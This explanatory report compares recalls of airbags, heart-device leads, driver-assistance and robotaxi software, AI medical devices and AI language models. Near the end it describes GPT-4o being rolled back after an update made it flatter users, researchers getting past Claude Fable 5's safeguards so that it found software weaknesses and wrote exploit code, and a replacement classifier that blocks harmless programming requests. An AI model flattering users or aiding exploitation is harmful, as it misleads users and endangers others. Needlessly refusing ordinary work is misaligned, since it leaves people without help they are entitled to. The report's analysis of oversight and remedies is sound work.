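Some owners think recall letters are advertising or a fraud. Others believe that the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seat belt will protect them. In a 2018 survey, 40 per cent gave inconvenience as the main reason for not having a repair done. Mobile mechanics reduced that inconvenience. Letters from state vehicle departments, which owners trust more than carmakers, increased repairs by an average of 219 per cent in 18 states.

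NHTSA cannot force anyone to have a car repaired. Australia refused to register unrepaired cars and reached 99.9 per cent completion. NHTSA objects that such a ban would fall hardest on poorer households, which own more of the old cars. That is a fair objection to a ban for every recall, but it is much weaker for the most dangerous inflators if the carmaker sends a mechanic to the owner's home or lends a car during the repair.

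### Sprint Fidelis: a part that is often safer left in

A car owner loses half a day to a recall. For someone with an implant, the repair is an operation.

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and shocks the heart if its rhythm becomes dangerous. The lead, an insulated wire that runs through a vein into the heart, senses the heartbeat and delivers the shock. If the lead fractures, the shock may not arrive. A damaged lead can also create electrical noise that the device detects as a dangerous rhythm, causing an unnecessary shock. *Early Experience with the Biotronik Protego ICD Lead* describes a patient with another maker's lead who had 39 such shocks.

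Scar tissue grows around a lead and attaches it to the vein and the heart. A surgeon who pulls or cuts the lead free can tear the vein or the heart, and the patient may bleed to death. The danger grows with the age of the lead and depends heavily on the surgeon's experience.

*Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, an analysis of 17 observational studies, counted 1,265 failures of all kinds in 136,509 lead-years (one lead-year is one lead in one patient for a year). Sprint Fidelis leads contributed 35,300 of those lead-years. If the other leads failed at a rate of 0.5 per 100 lead-years, they account for about 506 of the failures, which leaves 759 for Sprint Fidelis, or just over 2 per 100 lead-years. Even if every failure in the analysis had been in a Sprint Fidelis lead, the rate for those leads would have been 3.6 per 100 lead-years.

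If the operation causes a serious complication in 2 patients out of 100, the chance of a fracture exceeds the chance of a complication after a single year. This doesn't show that leaving the lead in is then riskier than removing it, because a serious complication is an injury, while a fracture is a broken wire that doctors can often deal with before it does serious harm. For example, the device may detect a sudden rise in the lead's electrical resistance.

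The comparison therefore needs four quantities:

- F is the chance that the old lead fails during the rest of the patient's life.
- G is the same chance for a new lead.
- h is the chance that a failure seriously harms the patient before doctors can treat it.
- c is the chance that an operation to replace the lead does serious harm.

A failed lead usually means an operation as well, so each failure carries both risks:

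expected harm if the lead stays = F × (h + c)

expected harm if a surgeon replaces it now = c + G × (h + c)

For a patient with ten years to live, a yearly failure rate of 2 per cent for the old lead and 0.5 per cent for a new one makes F 18 per cent and G 5 per cent. If h is 5 per cent, the chance of serious harm is 1.3 per cent with the old lead and 2.3 per cent with immediate replacement, so the old lead should stay. The values of h and c in the table are assumptions, and each row changes one thing about this patient.

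| Patient | Harm if the lead stays | Harm if replaced now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years to live, h = 5%, c = 2% | 1.3% | 2.3% | Leave |
| Old, firmly attached lead: c = 5% | 1.8% | 5.5% | Leave |
| Heart depends on the device for every beat: h = 30% | 5.9% | 3.6% | Replace |
| Thirty years to live | 3.2% | 3.0% | Nearly equal |
| Very experienced surgeon: c = 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | Nearly equal |

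The general advice to leave working leads alone fits the first two rows. It is weakest for patients whose hearts stop or slow dangerously without pacing, because a fracture can be an emergency within seconds. The decision is close for a young patient with a long life ahead, and waiting makes the eventual removal harder. If the lead has already failed or become infected, the patient needs an operation anyway, so the comparison no longer applies.

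A surgeon can also add a new lead and leave the old one in the vein. This avoids the most dangerous part of the operation, but it crowds the vein and makes any later removal harder. The best time to operate is often when the defibrillator's battery runs down, since the surgeon has to open the chest pocket then anyway.

The formula treats a painful series of shocks and a death as the same kind of harm, so a real decision needs more detail. It also assumes a constant failure rate, and the studies followed most patients for only two or three years, so any thirty-year forecast is doubtful. Still, it shows why the same method supports opposite decisions for airbags and leads. In a car, c is practically zero, so replacing the inflator is right as soon as a sound part is available.

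### Checking that the remedy is in place and works

Carmakers report to NHTSA every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired and how many they cannot reach. For example, NHTSA (2026) lists Toyota's figures for a recall of 152,927 vehicles over a different airbag fault. By the middle of 2026, Toyota had repaired 142,067, or 92.9 per cent. It classed 3,099 as unreachable and had removed 837 from the count. If both groups are excluded, the completion rate rises to 95.4 per cent.

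A regulator should look at both percentages, because a carmaker can improve the second one by writing cars off. In the Takata recall, carmakers could write off a car only if it was at least five years old, had been unregistered for three consecutive years and no longer appeared to be in service according to a recognised data source. Even so, records of scrapped and exported cars are unreliable, and some of the cars that carmakers class as unreachable are still on the road. Carmakers also report one figure for all the model years in a recall, so a good result among newer cars can hide a bad one among the oldest.

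These reports show that a mechanic fitted a part, but not that the part is sound. Testing that means removing inflators from cars and firing them. NHTSA ordered Takata to keep some of the removed inflators for testing, at first 5 per cent. Takata asked instead to keep a fixed number from each of 439 categories, based on carmaker, type and year of manufacture, in two climate zones (NHTSA describes the request in an amendment to the order). Sampling by category is better if the numbers are large enough, because a random 5 per cent might contain very few of a rare but dangerous type.

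When a remedy fails, the usual response is another recall. In March 2019, Honda recalled about 1.1 million vehicles because the replacement driver's airbag inflators it had fitted might burst, CollisionWeek reported. Unlike the like-for-like replacements, these inflators contained a drying agent meant to protect the propellant. NHTSA has also had to deal with failed remedies in driver-assistance software.

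NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to act, though it rarely does. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes a 2026 case about inflators unrelated to Takata. They were cheap aftermarket replacements, and some killed drivers in otherwise survivable crashes. Such parts would not appear in a carmaker's completion reports.

Whether inflators with a drying agent will stay safe as they age remains the largest open question. In May 2020 NHTSA decided not to require a recall of another 56 million Takata inflators that contain the agent, but said it would keep monitoring them, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020). An advocacy group criticised the agency for a lack of transparency. The decision was defensible as long as testing continued while the inflators aged.

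In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with this kind of inflator, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. None of the inflators had burst. Honda's monitoring had found signs that the propellant might be degrading in hot, humid regions. ConsumerAffairs' *Toyota recalls more than 314,000 vehicles over potentially deadly airbag defect* reports that Toyota had found no measurable deterioration, but its inflators were approaching the end of their estimated safe life. Some of the Toyotas had received these inflators as the remedy in an earlier Takata recall, so their owners must now return to the dealer. Toyota expected to have the new parts by early 2027.

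## Recalls of AI in cars and medical devices

Replacing a Takata airbag inflator required a mechanic, but Tesla can update a car's software overnight. By the end of 2025 it had updated almost 99 per cent of the two million vehicles in its recall of Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, which is far above the usual rate for American recalls. With software, it is now easier to reach the cars than to know whether the new version fixes the defect. NHTSA opened a second inquiry after the Autopilot recall, and another after a recall of Waymo's driverless taxis, to find out whether each remedy had worked.

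### When the defect is a behaviour

American law counts a fault in a vehicle's performance as a defect, so a car can have a safety defect even if none of its parts is broken. A carmaker therefore files the same form for software that drives badly as for a cracked bolt.

NHTSA's recall report form suits a bolt better than software. It has fields for the part number, the cause and how the new part differs from the old one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla gave no part number or cause. It described the defective component as all versions of Autosteer, the steering function, before the one with the remedy, and said the new software differs in that it contains the remedy. Airlines could identify the faulty Airbus software by its part number, but nobody outside Tesla could use Tesla's report to check what had changed or whether later versions kept the change.

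A defect in software behaviour is also harder to define than a cracked bolt, because the software may misbehave only at dusk, on wet roads or behind a certain kind of vehicle. The maker is best placed to identify these conditions because it has the driving data. It also writes the new version, tests it and reports how many cars have received it. NHTSA can demand documents and test cars itself, but unlike EASA, it does not have to approve a remedy before the maker sends it out.

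### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car at a set speed, at a distance from the car in front and within its lane. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

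NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving but too little to keep the driver attentive. The defect was therefore mainly in the controls around the driving software. Drivers predictably stopped watching the car, so it could be defective even when it steered exactly as Tesla intended.

Tesla said it did not concur with this analysis. It nevertheless decided on 5 December 2023 to recall all 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, some of them built in 2012, "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It expected to send out the first updates a week later. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA lists in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

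| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the steering function has switched off | Optional setting under which the speed control switches off too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A week's suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
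| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The main reason, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), was that 20 cars had crashed with the remedy already installed. Nine had hit something in front of them, six had lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, so all three earlier types of crash were still happening.

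NHTSA also tested cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The first part of the remedy was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the third part. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe that there's a lot of analysis" behind the remedy.

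None of the five parts dealt directly with slippery roads, although almost a third of the 467 crashes involved them. Tesla sent out a separate update to reduce hydroplaning but did not make it part of the recall, and NHTSA asked why. A maker that fixes a safety defect in an ordinary update avoids the letters to owners and the progress reports that a recall requires.

The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether it helped. Judging that requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy. These figures are useful because Tesla sent the update to some cars earlier than others, so comparing the two groups in the same week would remove the effects of weather and traffic. Even then, a count of 20 is so small that it is statistically compatible with an underlying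 average of about 12 to 31 crashes in such a period, so a remedy that prevented a third of all crashes could look the same as one that did nothing.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage measures how many cars received the update, not whether it worked. It includes cars whose owners never switched on the optional setting, and it would be the same if drivers ignored every new warning. Unlike a new airbag inflator, this remedy works only if it changes what drivers do.

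The query still appears to be open more than two and a half years after it began. That is a long time for two million owners to wait for an answer, particularly as Tesla has kept changing the software under investigation.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also drives on city streets, though the driver remains responsible. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because a test version of FSD might behave unsafely around intersections, such as by going straight from a turn-only lane. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023) gives the recall's completion rate as 96.5 per cent.

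In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD. About 2.9 million cars had the system by then. NHTSA had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or drove into the opposite lane. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) also mentions eleven reports of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

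That does not prove that the 2023 remedy failed, since there were eight times as many cars and Tesla had released many new versions. But a behaviour that one version corrects can return in a later one, and the completion figures would not show it. This is more likely with retrained models than with ordinary software, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Makers should rerun the test for every past defect on each new version.

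Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. If Tesla changed only how its cars handle that intersection, the same weakness could remain at others that look similar on camera.

A separate inquiry concerns FSD's performance in poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view, and to warn the driver. In the nine crashes under investigation, one of them fatal, it failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records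 that, as of March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including what Tesla means by "regressions" in its internal documents. Software engineers normally use the term for something that worked in one version and fails in the next.

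These inquiries depend heavily on Tesla's own records. In the visibility case, Tesla described limits in how it labels its data, and NHTSA thinks crashes may have gone unreported as a result. In the traffic-violation case, Tesla got more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The public can see even less. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described reports to NHTSA with important parts blacked out.

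Not every inquiry ends in a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little evidence of danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The software may well have braked when it should not have, but NHTSA can order a recall only for a fault that creates an unreasonable risk.

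### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, so nobody on board can correct a mistake. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing.

In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop sign. NHTSA described the incident when it opened an investigation that October. Schools in Austin, Texas, had used bus cameras to document 19 violations by early December. In one, a Waymo paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

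The cars had detected that they should stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes the defect as the cars setting off again before the school bus had switched off its lights or folded in its sign. It also mentions features that stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles. This suggests that the cars' programming to keep the road clear had overridden their programming to wait for the bus, though Waymo's description is too short to be sure.

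Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025, after it had finished updating its cars on 17 November. It said the update had "meaningfully improved" how the cars slow and stop for school buses (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

The Austin schools had asked Waymo to stay away while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient. The violations continued, and the schools had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). By then the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, had opened its own investigation. It is examining one incident on 12 January and another on 14 January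 that involved a bus on a special-needs route, both about two months after the update. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

In one January case, the model may not have been at fault. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the aggregator Head Topics and so a weak source, describes a Waymo car that stopped behind a bus and drove on after a remote employee wrongly told it that no children were present. If that is right, new driving software alone could not have prevented the violation. Waymo would also have had to change what it asks its remote staff, or stop letting them override a flashing red light.

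### Did Waymo's update work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after finding that most of the school bus incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when every vehicle already had the remedy. NHTSA removed the total from the public document, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents "most" refers to.

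NHTSA's count does not rule out that the update helped, because it probably covers more school days after the update than before it, and by then the schools were looking for violations. But the update clearly did not fix the defect, and Waymo was wrong to be so confident in December.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for part of the period. If the violations did stop in March, the reason was probably a change made after the recall remedy, which had been in the cars for four months by then. NHTSA could reasonably ask whether that change should have been a recall too, as it did with Tesla's hydroplaning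 update. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo says it is open to discussing how recall procedures should apply to software that keeps changing.

The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. It should collect most of these in simulation and on a closed track. Encounters with real buses can confirm the result, but they should not be the first test.

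### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The figure is the company's own, but its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If the figure is even roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have taken human-driven cars instead.

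But the schools had asked for much less than that. A car can have a good average safety record over millions of miles and still be unsafe beside a school bus. Keeping the cars away from schools for a few hours a day would have been a small burden for Waymo, and the company has accepted such limits elsewhere. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix, according to Head Topics. With hindsight, it should have done something similar around schools in Austin, at least until it had evidence that the update worked.

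A Waymo car also hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. No school bus was involved, and a careful human driver might have hit the child too. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices need the FDA's authorisation before sale, but some AI devices are still recalled. The best evidence comes from a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, which searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, followed by a delay or loss of function.

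About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study linked this to missing clinical validation, meaning that the maker had reported no test of the device on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows, usually without a clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Hospitals may then find the errors that a trial would have found.

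The study cannot prove this, however. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but had more than 90 per cent of the recalls. They may sell more units or keep better records, and either would increase recalls for reasons unrelated to validation. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a device that nobody checks will not be recalled. Some of the products are whole scanners with an AI function, so their recalls may have nothing to do with the AI model.

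The 43 per cent is probably too high as a forecast for a new device. Many of the 950 devices were recent, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for six months is an early one. The researchers stopped counting before some of the later recalls had happened.

### Approving a change before anyone needs it

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement poorly suits a model that its developer could improve several times a year, and it can delay the repair of a known defect by months.

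In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with the device and may later make the changes in it without asking again. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
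- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails a test in the plan, the developer may not release it under the plan.

The main advantage is that the developer commits to a pass mark before it knows the result. NHTSA and the public had no such pass mark for Tesla's warnings or Waymo's behaviour at school buses, which is partly why it is hard to tell whether those remedies were adequate.

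### An example: a model that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a model flags suspected collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Its plan allows retraining on new images. Each new version must then pass these tests on X-rays from hospitals that did not supply the training data:

- It finds at least 87 per cent of collapsed lungs, at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence range.
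- It finds at least 85 per cent on each type of X-ray detector.
- It raises a false alarm on at most 10 per cent of X-rays without a collapsed lung.

A year later, a hospital notices that the model misses many cases in X-rays from a new type of detector. The developer finds that it catches only 70 of 100 cases there, against 92 of 100 elsewhere. If a tenth of all X-rays come from the new detector, the overall rate is still almost 90 per cent (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.8), so the defect would not have been visible in the average.

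As an interim measure, the developer tells hospitals not to rely on the model with the new detector, and it retrains the model with images from that detector. The retrained version finds 276 of 300 collapsed lungs in the test, or 92 per cent, with a range of about 88 to 95. On the new detector it finds 91 of 100. False alarms stay at 8 per cent. The retrained version passes, and the developer can release it without a new submission.

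Other fixes would have a different result:

| Proposed change | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on images from the new detector; all tests passed | Release it under the plan |
| The same, but false alarms rise to 13 per cent | Not release it; a higher limit needs the FDA's agreement |
| Replace the model with one of a different design | Probably file a new submission, because the plan covers only retraining |
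| Extend the model to children | File a new submission, because the patients are different |
| Let the model clear normal X-rays without a radiologist | File a new submission, because the intended use is different |

The last change would make the model's errors far more dangerous, even if its accuracy stayed the same. At present a missed case waits longer for a radiologist, but after the change no radiologist would look at it.

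The plan speeds up the repair but does not cancel the recall. A company that changes a device to reduce a risk to health must still report the change to the FDA, generally within ten working days, even if it had permission in advance. Hospitals also need to know, because they may want to recheck X-rays that the old version did not flag.

The developer also wrote the tests before anyone knew about the defect. If none of the test images came from the new detector, a version with the same fault would pass. The plan therefore needs a rule for adding test images when hospitals buy new equipment or report a failure, and the developer should check every repair against the cases that revealed the defect.

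## Withdrawing an AI model that other systems depend on

On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for every user, three days after launching it. A US government order had left the company no time for a narrower response. A developer can easily switch off a model that runs only on servers it and its partners control. Planning for the effects on customers is harder, because the developer does not know what all of them use the model for, and each has built a different system around it.

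### What customers build around a model

Most companies that use a general-purpose language model send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back, rather than running their own copy. Suppose an insurer uses such a model to sort incoming claims. Its engineers have written a page of instructions for the model, a small program that expects the answer in a fixed format, and a rule that sends doubtful claims to a clerk. They adjusted all three by trial and error, using one version of one model, until few of its mistakes got through.

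A supplier can measure whether a replacement airbag inflator fits the steering wheel. No comparable specification exists for a replacement language model, so an insurer that uses a language model to process claims can only find out whether a new one is a suitable replacement by running old claims through it.

Thousands of products may share a model. Suppose 2,000 products send it a total of 100 million requests a day, and a defect produces a dangerous answer once in 10 million requests. That is ten dangerous answers a day, but the average product, with 50,000 requests a day, gets one only every 200 days, so its maker may well dismiss it as a one-off. The developer could see the pattern if the makers reported their cases, but it would still struggle to judge the severity, because the same wrong number might end up in a school essay or a drug dose. Calculating a deadline as EASA does for aircraft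 requires both the frequency of the dangerous answers and their consequences, and with a shared model, one company knows the frequency while others know the consequences.

A withdrawal also stops all 2,000 products at once, whatever the risk in each. The developer could keep the model running for customers who would be in more danger without it, but only if it had identified them beforehand.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot recall those copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other people had copies, and someone posted one on the same site. The model remained about as available as before, but programs that fetched it from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the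 address. The carmakers in the Takata recall had registration records to work from, though the addresses were unreliable, whereas nobody registers downloaded models.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

A new model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled. Researchers call such a case a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 old claims through both models:

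| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls from 10 to 7 per cent, and the negative flip rate is 3 per cent. The insurer cannot calculate the negative flip rate from the two error rates, so it has to compare the models case by case. With the same error totals, there could be no negative flips, if the old model also made all 70 of the new model's errors, or as many as 70, if it made none of them.

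The effect of those 30 cases depends on the checks around the model. Say the insurer's checks catch 80 of the old model's 100 errors, because its engineers designed them with those errors in mind, so 20 get through. After the update, the checks catch 32 of the 40 errors that remain, and 8 get through. If they catch none of the 30 new errors, which nobody has seen before, 38 get through in total. The product then lets through nearly twice as many errors as before, even though the model makes 30% fewer. The update helps the insurer only if its checks happen to catch more than 18 of the 30 new errors.

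The check on an AI model's output is often a person who has learned when to trust the model. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the human-AI team perform worse, because the person keeps trusting the AI in cases it used to get right but now gets wrong. They also found, on three high-stakes prediction tasks, that ordinary retraining did not produce updates compatible with what the person had learned.

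Yan and colleagues measured negative flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), and Xie and colleagues found them across a standard set of language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). In both studies, training the new model to stay close to the old one, particularly where the old one was right, reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer replaces a large language model that a customer has fine-tuned. Even when the customer's training procedure stayed the same, the update caused negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced these by up to 40 per cent in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

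A change in the format of a model's answers can also break a product. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Responding to an earlier version of the study, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rightly objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A programmer could remove the marks in a minute, but until someone notices the problem, a product that runs the code automatically will fail whether or not the model has lost any ability.

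These results all come from benchmarks. They show that negative flips are normal, but not how much harm the flips do in products with their own checks.

### How long an ordinary replacement takes

Developers retire old models routinely, and their notices give a rough idea of how much time customers get when nothing is wrong.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 6 months |
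| GPT-4 32k (OpenAI) | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2025 | 12 months |
| Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. This period doesn't measure how long customers need to switch to another model. A small company may finish in an afternoon, while a maker of medical software that has to repeat its validation may find three months barely enough.

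Chatbot users can get much less notice before a model is withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. OpenAI could easily reverse the removal because no regulator or defect had required it. A developer that withdraws a popular model because it is dangerous should expect similar protests, but cannot respond by restoring the model.

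### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

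This is the same sequence as in aviation, an interim measure followed by a permanent correction. It took about as long as the Airbus software campaign, but no mechanics had to travel. OpenAI's own tests had not detected the problem, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

The rollback was easy partly because the old version had been in service until a few days before, so it still suited everything that people had built around it. After a year, when customers have adjusted their products to the new version, going back is itself an update with negative flips. In the insurer's example, returning to the old model would fix 30 cases and break 60. That may still be right if the 30 errors are dangerous and the 60 are merely annoying, but someone has to review the cases before deciding.

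Many developers let customers choose between a model name that always leads to the newest version and a dated version that stays the same. The dated version protects a product from unannounced changes, but if it is defective, the product keeps using it until the product's maker switches to another version or the developer shuts that version down.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order against Fable 5 came after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. With certain prompts, the model identified software weaknesses, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government then applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use.

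Export controls govern who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe to use. This control barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Airbus, by contrast, had records good enough to identify the affected aircraft. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

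Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious. In its tests, many less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when the model was suspended. Anthropic was testing its own product, but others can easily check the claim because most of the comparison models were commercially available.

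The government could not have had those results when it acted, because Anthropic reviewed the evidence with it over the following two weeks. As with the A320 software, acting on a suspicion was easier to defend because it caused fairly little disruption. Few products could have come to depend on the model in three days, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. The same order would have been much harder to defend if the model had been in use for a year.

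Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Several things made that possible:

- Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. By its account this blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.
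- Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, again according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.
- Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic's security commitments mattered, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, which reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to them. Fortune (2026) quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but another developer could not test a model against that criterion. Anthropic's account mentions no pass mark that the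 new safeguards had to meet.

When the classifier blocks a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The benchmark group BridgeMind reran its tests after the withdrawn model returned and reported that scores had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 for debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 for restructuring code, because so many tasks went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has verified these figures. Even if the real drop is smaller, a product maker now has to test two models under one name and cannot fully predict which will answer.

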